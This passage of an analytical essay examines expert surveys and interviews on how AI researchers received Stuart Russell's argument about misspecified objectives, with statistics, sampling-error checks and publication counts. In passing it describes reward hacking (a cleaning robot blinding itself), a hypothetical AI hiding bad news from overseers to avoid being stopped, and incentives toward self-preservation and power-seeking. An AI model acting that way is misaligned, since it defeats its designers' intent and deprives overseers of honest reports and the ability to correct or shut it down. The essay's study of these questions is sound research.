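The share of respondents who chose the strongest of the three yes answers quadrupled between 2016 and 2022, then fell by more than a third in 2023. The combined share for all three yes answers kept rising, from 70% in 2016 to 82% in 2022 and 86% in 2023.

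Answers about the value of the work changed more. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives the figures for the 2023 distribution, based on 1,321 answers, while Grace, Stewart and colleagues show it only in a chart.

| Value of working on the problem today, compared with other problems in AI | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much less valuable | 22% | 10% | 8% |
| Less valuable | 41% | 30% | 22% |
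| As valuable | 28% | 33% | 39% |
| More valuable | 7% | 19% | 22% |
| Much more valuable | 1.4% | 8% | 9% |
| At least as valuable | 36% | 60% | 70% |

In 2016, 63% of respondents thought work on this problem less valuable than work on other problems, and 8% thought it more valuable. In 2023 the two groups were nearly equal, at 30% and 31%. Grace, Stewart and colleagues write that participants in 2023 did not generally think it more valuable to work on this problem than on others. That is correct, but it would also have been correct in 2016, when far more respondents thought the work less valuable. At least a third of the 2016 respondents must have thought both that the problem was important and that work on it was less valuable than other work. In 2023 no more than 30% can have held both views.

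The share of respondents who called the problem harder or much harder than other problems also rose, from 33% in 2016 to 57% in both later surveys. If anything, that should have made a year of work on it look less productive, so the rise in perceived value must have other causes.

In 2023, AI Impacts added a question that helps separate the claims Russell's passage combines. About 650 respondents judged how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. According to Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 82% thought it likely or very likely that such systems would find unexpected ways to achieve goals, which is close to Russell's point about omitted variables. "Take actions to attain power", which is close to his claim about acquiring resources, was the only trait with a median answer below an even chance. If researchers in 2016 made the same distinction,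 many of them said yes to the argument because of its claim about objectives rather than its claim about power.

### Whether the changes exceed sampling error

For two independent random samples, the 95% margin of error on the difference between two shares is about

1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

Support for safety research rose 19 points, from 49% of 167 people to 68% of 263. The 95% margin of error for that difference is 1.96 × √(0.0015 + 0.0008), or about 9 points, so the rise is very unlikely to be due to chance.

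The number of answers about Russell's argument is less certain. The 2016 estimate is about 150. In 2023, the questions about the argument and about priority drew almost the same number of answers (1,322 and 1,329), so both probably drew about 260 in 2022.

| Result | Change 2016 to 2022 | Margin | Change 2022 to 2023 | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted more priority for safety research | +19 | 9 | +2 | 6 |
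| Top two answers on importance | +19 | 10 | −4 | 7 |
| "Among the most important" | +16 | 6 | −8 | 5 |
| Work at least as valuable | +24 | 10 | +10 | 6 |
| Problem harder or much harder | +24 | 10 | 0 | 7 |

Every change from 2016 to 2022 is well outside its margin of error. From 2022 to 2023, the only changes well outside their margins are the fall in the share choosing the top answer on importance and the further rise in ratings of value.

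The four extra venues in the 2023 survey could explain the fall in the top answer only if their authors answered very differently from NeurIPS and ICML authors. If NeurIPS and ICML authors had made up half of the 2023 respondents and 21% of them had still chosen the top answer, only 5% of the other half could have chosen it for the total to be 13%. Grace, Stewart and colleagues report that, where they checked, respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML had very similar opinions to the full sample.

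### New people or changed minds

The surveys show that the field's answers changed. They don't show that anyone changed their mind, because the field itself had mostly changed.

The 2016 organizers contacted 1,634 authors. In 2022 AI Impacts contacted about 4,271 people, roughly half of the authors at the same two conferences, so the whole group had grown to about 8,500. Even if every author from 2015 had still been publishing there, they would have made up only 19% of it. Support for more safety research could therefore have risen from 49% to 68% without any of these earlier authors changing their minds, as long as about 72% of the newcomers supported it, which is plausible.

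Some indirect evidence suggests that replacement wasn't the main cause. AI Impacts found that 58% of all 2023 respondents gave an extremely bad outcome of HLMI at least a 5% chance, compared with 51% of those who had been in their field for at least ten years and so had entered it before the 2016 survey. If these veterans were also about 6 points lower on the priority question, about 64% of them wanted more safety research in 2023, far more than the 49% of all respondents in 2016. But the gap could be larger on that question.

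### A different kind of respondent

Self-selection can produce a false upward trend only if it gets stronger between surveys. If supporters were always more likely to answer by the same margin, every survey would overstate support by a similar amount and the measured change would be roughly right. If the 2016 respondents were typical of the field and opinion did not change, self-selection could explain the 19-point rise by 2022 only if that year's respondents were 23 points more favourable than the 83% who did not respond (0.83 × 23 = 19).

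Self-selection might have grown after the 2016 survey. AI Impacts says that the paper on that survey was the 16th most discussed paper in the world in 2017, so by 2022 many researchers could have recognized the survey and known that it would ask about extinction.

Answers to two other questions in the same surveys are evidence against this explanation, because an influx of respondents worried about AI risk should have raised both of the following figures. The share who gave the argument for an intelligence explosion a better than 60% chance of being broadly correct was 29% in 2016, 33% in 2022 and 29% in 2023. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome from HLMI was 5% in all three years. The mean rose from 9% to 14% in 2022, which could mean that a few more very worried people answered that year, but it was back at 9% in 2023 while support for safety research stayed at about 70%.

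Researchers came to want much more safety research, but their median estimate of the probability of catastrophe did not rise. Their median estimate for an extremely good outcome fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in both later ESPAI surveys.

### A different status quo

Respondents to the priority question compared the amount of safety research they wanted with the amount being done at the time, which had grown by 2022. If opinions about the right amount had stayed the same, fewer people would have wanted more in 2022. On this reading, the 19-point rise understates how far opinion moved.

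But a respondent may think of priority as a share of all AI research. Suppose, to invent some figures, that safety research received $10 million out of $1 billion in 2016 and $100 million out of $50 billion in 2022. Someone who thought in both years that about 1% was right would have answered "about the same" in 2016 and "much more" in 2022, when the share had fallen to 0.2%. Her opinion would not have changed, and her view of Russell's argument might not have either. A researcher who thinks precautions should grow with the power of the technology could also change her answer as AI systems improved, without changing her opinion.

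This can't explain the answers about importance, which don't refer to the current level of effort. It might explain some of the rise in value, because respondents compared Russell's problem with other problems in AI, some of which had been solved or had attracted many researchers.

Expected timing seems to have mattered too, but only after 2022. Between 2016 and 2022, the aggregate forecast for an even chance of HLMI moved only from 2061 to 2060, while the share who thought work on the problem was at least as valuable as other work rose by 24 points. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast moved 13 years closer, to 2047, and that share rose by another 10 points, but the rating of the problem's importance did not rise. One would expect this if many researchers had already accepted that the problem was important but thought it was too early to work on it. However, a single year's change is weak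 evidence, and ChatGPT and two widely publicized open letters on AI safety also came out between those two surveys.

### The matched panels

The way to tell changed minds from new people is to ask the same people again, and the organizers have tried this twice.

In 2019, 84 people from the 2016 survey replied again, and Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues could match 49 of them to their earlier forecasts of HLMI. The year by which this panel gave HLMI an even chance moved from 2062 to 2076, while the year for the wider samples moved only from 2058 to 2060. The panel's shift was not statistically significant. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues report no panel results in their main text on the priority of safety research or on Russell's argument. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues list the 2016 respondents among the people they surveyed on safety, but don't report their answers separately in the main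 text.

AI Impacts made a second attempt in 2022. It contacted everyone who had completed the 2016 or 2019 surveys and gave them the same questions as before, instead of drawing new ones at random. This design could show whether individual researchers had changed their answers. The report on the 2022 survey describes the panel but gives no results from it.

Even a full set of panel answers could reveal only large changes in opinion. Each person in 2016 seems to have received either Russell's argument or the priority question, so the 84 people who replied in 2019 would provide about 42 pairs of answers to each. If 30% of them had switched between wanting more safety research and not wanting more, the margin of error on the net change would be about 1.96 × √(0.3/42), or 17 points. That would barely be precise enough to distinguish a rise as large as the field's from no change. The answers would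 still be useful, because if most of the 42 people gave the same answer twice, new people would be a more likely explanation for the field's rise.

### Opinion since 2023

Grace ran the survey again in 2024, but AI Impacts still described the results as "coming soon" in its FAQ of 31 October 2025. Its latest published answers at that point were from October 2023. The forecasts had moved by 13 years in the year before October 2023, so the 2023 answers are a poor guide to what researchers think today.

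Some other answers in the 2023 survey suggest that the 70% should not be read as alarm. When 1,345 respondents rated eleven worrying scenarios, misinformation caused the most concern. The scenario closest to Russell's argument, in which a powerful AI system causes a catastrophe because its goals are "not set right", came seventh in Grace, Stewart and colleagues' ranking. In another question, 55% said that people's concerns about future risks from AI were almost entirely or to a large extent due to misunderstandings of AI research. Wanting more safety research also evidently did not imply wanting slower AI progress. Asked what speed of progress would make them most optimistic, 38% of respondents chose faster and 35% slower.

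More recent surveys of researchers are hard to connect to this series. AI Impacts mentions a 2025 survey by O'Donovan and colleagues that was 53% larger than its own, which would mean about 4,250 respondents, and had a response rate of 4%. AI Impacts considers that survey's methods weaker, partly because outsiders can't check how the organizers chose whom to invite. In a separate 2025 survey of 111 experts, Field found two camps, one seeing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent, which disagreed about the importance of AI safety. Most of these experts thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but that is a different question from whether society should do more safety research than it does now, and the sample is too small to extend the trend.

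## Whether researchers had taken the argument up

Uptake is the extent to which researchers know an argument, accept it and let it change their work. A researcher can call an argument important in a survey and never think about it again. Researchers have to come across the argument, understand it and accept it, and they may then want others to work on the problem or work on it themselves. These steps don't always happen in order. For example, a graduate student whose supervisor assigns a project on reward design can work on misspecified objectives for years without any view on advanced AI.

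The 2016 questionnaire covered the middle of this sequence much better than either end.

| Step | Nearest question in 2016 | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Having met the argument | How much respondents had thought about HLMI and its effects | The organizers supplied the argument |
| Understanding it | An optional comment box | The comments are unpublished |
| Accepting it | Whether it points at an important problem | One verdict covered several claims |
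| Wanting others to work on it | The value of the work; society's priority for AI safety research | Neither question specified who should do the work |
| Working on it oneself | Main areas of research, in the respondent's own words | There was no question about work on safety |

### Prior thought about advanced AI

The organizers printed Russell's passage directly above the questions about it, so someone who had never heard of the argument could read it in half a minute and say yes. Their closest measure of familiarity was a question on the last page about how much thought respondents had previously given to when HLMI, or something similar, would be developed. The descriptions below come from AI Impacts' printout, and the percentages come from Grace and colleagues.

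| Amount of thought | Description of the answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Very little | Can't remember thinking about it | 6% |
| A little | It has come up in conversation a few times | 27% |
| A moderate amount | Reads something about it now and again | 28% |
| A lot | Has thought enough to have their own views | 31% |
| A great deal | It has been a particular interest | 8% |

Thirty-nine percent of respondents had thought enough about the timing of HLMI to have their own views. This figure doesn't show how many had thought about what those machines would optimize. Someone might have firm opinions about the growth of computing power and none about objectives. A roboticist who had spent a year repairing bad reward functions could truthfully have answered "very little" to the question about timing.

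The organizers also asked how much respondents had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. That topic is closer to Russell's subject, although it includes unemployment and much else. Grace and colleagues' table gives only the answers about timing.

If the people who read Russell's passage roughly resembled the whole sample, about 61% of them had no developed views about when HLMI would arrive, and 70% said the argument points at an important problem, so about 31% or more must have belonged to both groups. Some of them may have already known the argument, but many were probably reacting to something new.

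### What researchers thought other people got wrong

The block on misunderstandings of AI research, on page four, shows what some researchers associated with AI risk before they reached Russell's passage on page six. One person sorted the descriptions that 74 of the 118 respondents gave into categories, and another checked the result, according to AI Impacts. The main categories were:

| Misunderstanding | Number of people |
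|---|---|
| Underestimating how far away general AI is at the current rate | 13 |
| Thinking AI will control us or come into conflict with us | 11 |
| Overestimating the state of the art in other ways | 10 |
| Underestimating the distance to general, open-ended abilities | 9 |
| Expecting humans to become obsolete | 7 |
| Being too influenced by fiction | 7 |
| Expecting AI to be human-like or sentient | 6 |
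| Expecting sudden or surprising events | 5 |
| Thinking AI will go outside its programming | 5 |
| Being influenced by poor reporting | 5 |

The category counts add up to 102, so some descriptions fell into more than one category. About a third of these entries were complaints that people think AI is more advanced than it is. Only two people said others overestimate the distance to strong AI, and only two said others underestimate its systemic social risks.

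Complaints about films and sentient machines don't address Russell's argument, which he begins by setting consciousness aside. They suggest that when these researchers thought of people worried about AI, they often pictured people whose fears came from films like *The Terminator*. But the researchers had been asked about misunderstandings, so one who knew Russell's argument and agreed with it could have given the same answer. Asking for the best reason to worry about advanced AI would have better tested whether researchers already knew the argument.

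### A research agenda in the last week

On 21 June 2016, a week before the survey closed, researchers from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which turned part of Russell's argument into projects for machine learning researchers. The paper discussed accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design. It listed five problems, two of which arise from a wrong objective function. In "reward hacking", a system finds an easy way to score well that defeats the designer's purpose. A cleaning robot, for example, might switch off its own vision so that it sees no mess. "Negative side effects" occur when the objective covers a task and ignores everything else. A robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase in its path.

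The vase is one of Russell's omitted variables. However, Amodei and colleagues argued that researchers can discuss such failures productively without invoking superintelligent agents, and that invoking them can lead to needless speculation. Announcing the paper for Google in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Olah (2016) described most earlier discussion of AI safety risks as "very hypothetical and speculative".

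They also suggested experiments. One approach to side effects is to subtract a penalty for changing the environment:

score = reward for the task − penalty × distance between the present state and the starting state

This simple version fails because the robot would also resist changes that other people make. A better version compares the results of the robot's plan with what would have happened if it had stood still. But standing still isn't always harmless, for instance when the robot is carrying something heavy. A researcher with a free month could start working on a problem like this, whereas Russell's passage didn't describe a project for respondents to try.

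Amodei and colleagues wrote that wrong objectives had been studied less than problems such as how a robot can explore safely. The lack of concrete projects may be one reason most respondents called work on Russell's problem less valuable than other work. The paper came out in the last of the survey's eight weeks, so few respondents can have read it before answering. The 2016 results are therefore mostly a baseline from before this agenda existed.

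### Gates's interviews

An interviewer can find out separately whether researchers know an argument, accept it and are willing to work on the problem. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers, 38 of whom were PhD students. According to Gates's project page, *Interviews*, 92 came from a random selection of people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML in 2021, and contacts recommended the other five. Gates emailed them without mentioning AI safety, paid them and talked to them for most of an hour. Gates recalls that the response rate was usually below 5%, so the sample probably over-represents sociable people with time to spare.

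Gates asked interviewees to imagine an AI chief executive told to maximize profit while trying not to exploit people, run out of money or cause side effects. The argument was that people find it hard to translate such wishes into mathematics, so highly intelligent systems will fail to optimize exactly what their designers intended, which is dangerous. Of the 95 interviewees who responded to this argument, 55 (58%) called it valid at some point in the interview and 58 called it invalid, so at least 18 did both.

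Gates's second argument was that the same AI might leave bad news out of its memos to keep people from interrupting its plans. Of the 91 who responded, 55 (60%) at some point accepted that highly intelligent systems would have an incentive to avoid being shut off or limited, and that this is dangerous. Russell's passage combines both claims. Of the 68 academics who responded to both of Gates's arguments, only 44% called both valid.

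Most of the objections were about engineering. Some interviewees expected researchers to solve the problem in the normal course of developing AI, or expected testing to catch failures before release. Others said nobody would design the objective that way, people would oversee the system, or perfect alignment with human intentions was unnecessary. Seventeen interviewees were more concerned about people misusing AI.

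About 70% of the reinforcement learning researchers called the argument about objectives valid, compared with about 43% of those in computer vision. Each group had only about 20 people, so the gap could be partly due to chance. Reinforcement learning researchers also routinely write reward functions, and that experience may make the argument more convincing to them.

#### Accepting an argument without having heard of the field

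About three quarters of the interviewees had heard of AI safety, but only 41% had heard of "AI alignment", the usual term for research on making AI systems pursue what people intend. Of the 55 people who called the argument about objectives valid, 30 had not heard of alignment. They may have come across the idea under another name, but this is strong evidence that people can accept such an argument without following the debate about it.

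After Gates (2022) published 11 transcripts in *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, a reader commented that they showed many researchers were well aware of arguments about AI risk. Gates replied that most people in the larger NeurIPS and ICML sample hadn't thought much about the future beyond 50 years or heard of AI alignment. Five of the 11 transcripts came from researchers who had been recommended, and who had thought about these topics an unusual amount.

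#### From acceptance to work

Gates also asked some interviewees whether they would work on alignment. Fifty have recorded responses to both this question and the argument about objectives.

| View of the argument about objectives | Already working on long-term safety | Interested, with reservations | Not interested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called it valid at some point (37 people) | 3 | 9 | 25 |
| Never called it valid (13 people) | 0 | 4 | 9 |

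About two thirds of people were not interested in working on the problem, whether or not they accepted the argument, so acceptance seems to have had little to do with interest. The comparison is weak because Gates tended not to ask people who rejected the arguments about their interest, to avoid annoying them. The 13 sceptics who were asked may have been unusually open to the subject. Still, 25 of the 37 people who accepted the argument did not want to work on the problem.

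Researchers' reasons for not working on AI safety had more to do with their own circumstances than with the argument. They had other research interests, lacked the right skills, were not at the forefront of such research, or wanted to see examples in current systems first. Almost all of those who were interested said they would need to learn more, or need a more specific research question or better incentives.

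Five or six months later, Gates wrote to 86 of the interviewees, and 82 replied. Forty-two said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, but only 12 said it had led them to do anything new in their work. None of those 12 had expressed interest in working on alignment during the interview, so stated interest didn't predict action here. It may still have some predictive value, because 11 of the interested people replied, and if they had been as likely to act as everyone else, there would have been roughly a one in six chance that none of them did.

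These interviews took place six years later, so they are only indirect evidence of opinion in 2016. A friendly interviewer explained the arguments and answered objections, which may have encouraged people to agree. The people who coded the answers also knew the purpose of the study and didn't systematically check each other's work.

### Familiarity with safety concepts

Everyone in Field's survey, published in 2025, rated the same terms on a scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well", so it provides a more uniform measure of familiarity. Two of the terms, "AI alignment problem" and "instrumental convergence", correspond closely to parts of Russell's argument. Instrumental convergence is the tendency of intelligent agents to pursue certain subgoals, such as self-preservation, whatever their main goal is.

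| Concept | Had never heard of it or had only heard of it | Knew it well or fairly well |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | 33% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising systems more capable than people) | 58% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition (acting on what people would want if wiser and better informed) | 77% | 8% |

Only 21% of these experts knew instrumental convergence, the standard term for Russell's claim about self-preservation, well or fairly well. Field's abstract wrongly gives this as the share who had heard of it. More had heard of it, but most knew little or nothing about it.

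Researchers can know an idea without knowing the term for it. In the same survey, 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AI, many more than knew the term well. Machine learning's own terms are often unfamiliar too. Forty-three per cent had never heard of empirical risk minimization, or had only heard of it, although it is the textbook name for fitting a model by minimizing its average error on the training data.

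Field found that people who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to think catastrophic risks were overstated, and suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity rather than disagreement. The correlation was weak (−0.23), so familiarity accounted for only about 5% of the variation in answers. Much of the correlation could also have come from the AI safety researchers in the sample, who knew the terms and strongly disagreed that the risks were overstated. They made up only about 9% of respondents, and Field recruited most of them through a fellowship programme on AI safety.

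The response rate was about 10%, and most people answered long after ChatGPT had made AI risk a common topic in the news. Familiarity among NIPS and ICML authors in 2016 was probably lower, but nobody measured it.

### Safety's share of published papers

Publication records don't depend on what researchers say about themselves. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics, including NeurIPS and ICML. The share of papers on AI safety rose from 0.5% (about 35 papers) in 2020 to 6.4% (about 1,290 papers) in 2025.

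To count as safety, a paper had to be mainly about aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misalignment, misuse and loss of control. Each paper could belong to only one class. Work on the robustness of narrow systems went into a separate class, as did work on discrimination and privacy. (Silva's aim was to show that safety research neglects harm to Black people, for which the boundary between safety and ethics matters a great deal.)

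The measured share of safety research depends on how it is defined. *Still a drop in the bucket*, an analysis by Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), used a much broader definition and put safety at about 2% of all AI research from 2018 to 2023. That is four times Silva's figure for 2020, though the two analyses also drew on different sets of papers. ETO warns that its classifier sometimes includes papers it shouldn't.

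Neither estimate measures uptake of Russell's argument. Silva's analysis counts studies of how to stop chatbots from explaining how to make explosives as safety research, although the danger there comes from the user and not from a misspecified objective. It might exclude a paper on designing better rewards for a warehouse robot, even if Russell's passage inspired it. Some of the growth also reflects the arrival of highly capable language models, since there were few to study in 2020. Silva's count starts four years after the survey, so it can't show what 2016 respondents were working on.

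### Support without a change of topic

Nearly half of the 2016 respondents wanted society to give AI safety research more priority, and that share later rose to about 70%. Yet researchers published little of it. Silva classified only one paper in 200 as safety research in 2020.

This does not show that the respondents were insincere. Suppose a field has 10,000 researchers, 100 of whom work on safety, and everyone in the field thinks the number should be 300. All 10,000 would answer "more" in a survey, but only 200 would need to change topic, and 9,700 could consistently keep working on something else. The best people to move would be those with suitable skills, and a specialist in speech recognition might reasonably conclude that others are better suited.

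Moving into safety research is also harder than supporting it in a survey. PhD students often depend on a supervisor's grant, and established researchers who change fields give up years of expertise. In 2016 there were few obvious safety projects to join, and researchers who wanted more funding for safety could not create it by saying so in a survey.

But researchers can also use the division of labour as an excuse. If all 9,900 people outside safety assume that others will move into it, nobody will, even if each of them sincerely wants more safety research. The survey answers don't distinguish researchers who have good reasons to stay where they are from those who are waiting for someone else to move.

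Researchers may also publish on safety without having accepted Russell's argument, because the topic has become fashionable or companies have started hiring for it. So neither the 0.5% in 2020 nor the rise to 6.4% shows what share of authors were persuaded.

The survey's organizers were able to contact the 2016 respondents again and match some of them to their earlier answers. They could therefore test the connection more directly, by checking whether people who called Russell's problem very important later published more on safety than people who dismissed it. About 150 people answered the question, and some 60 of them gave one of the top two ratings. If one in twenty of those 60 had moved into safety research, that would be three people, too few to tell an effect of the argument from chance.
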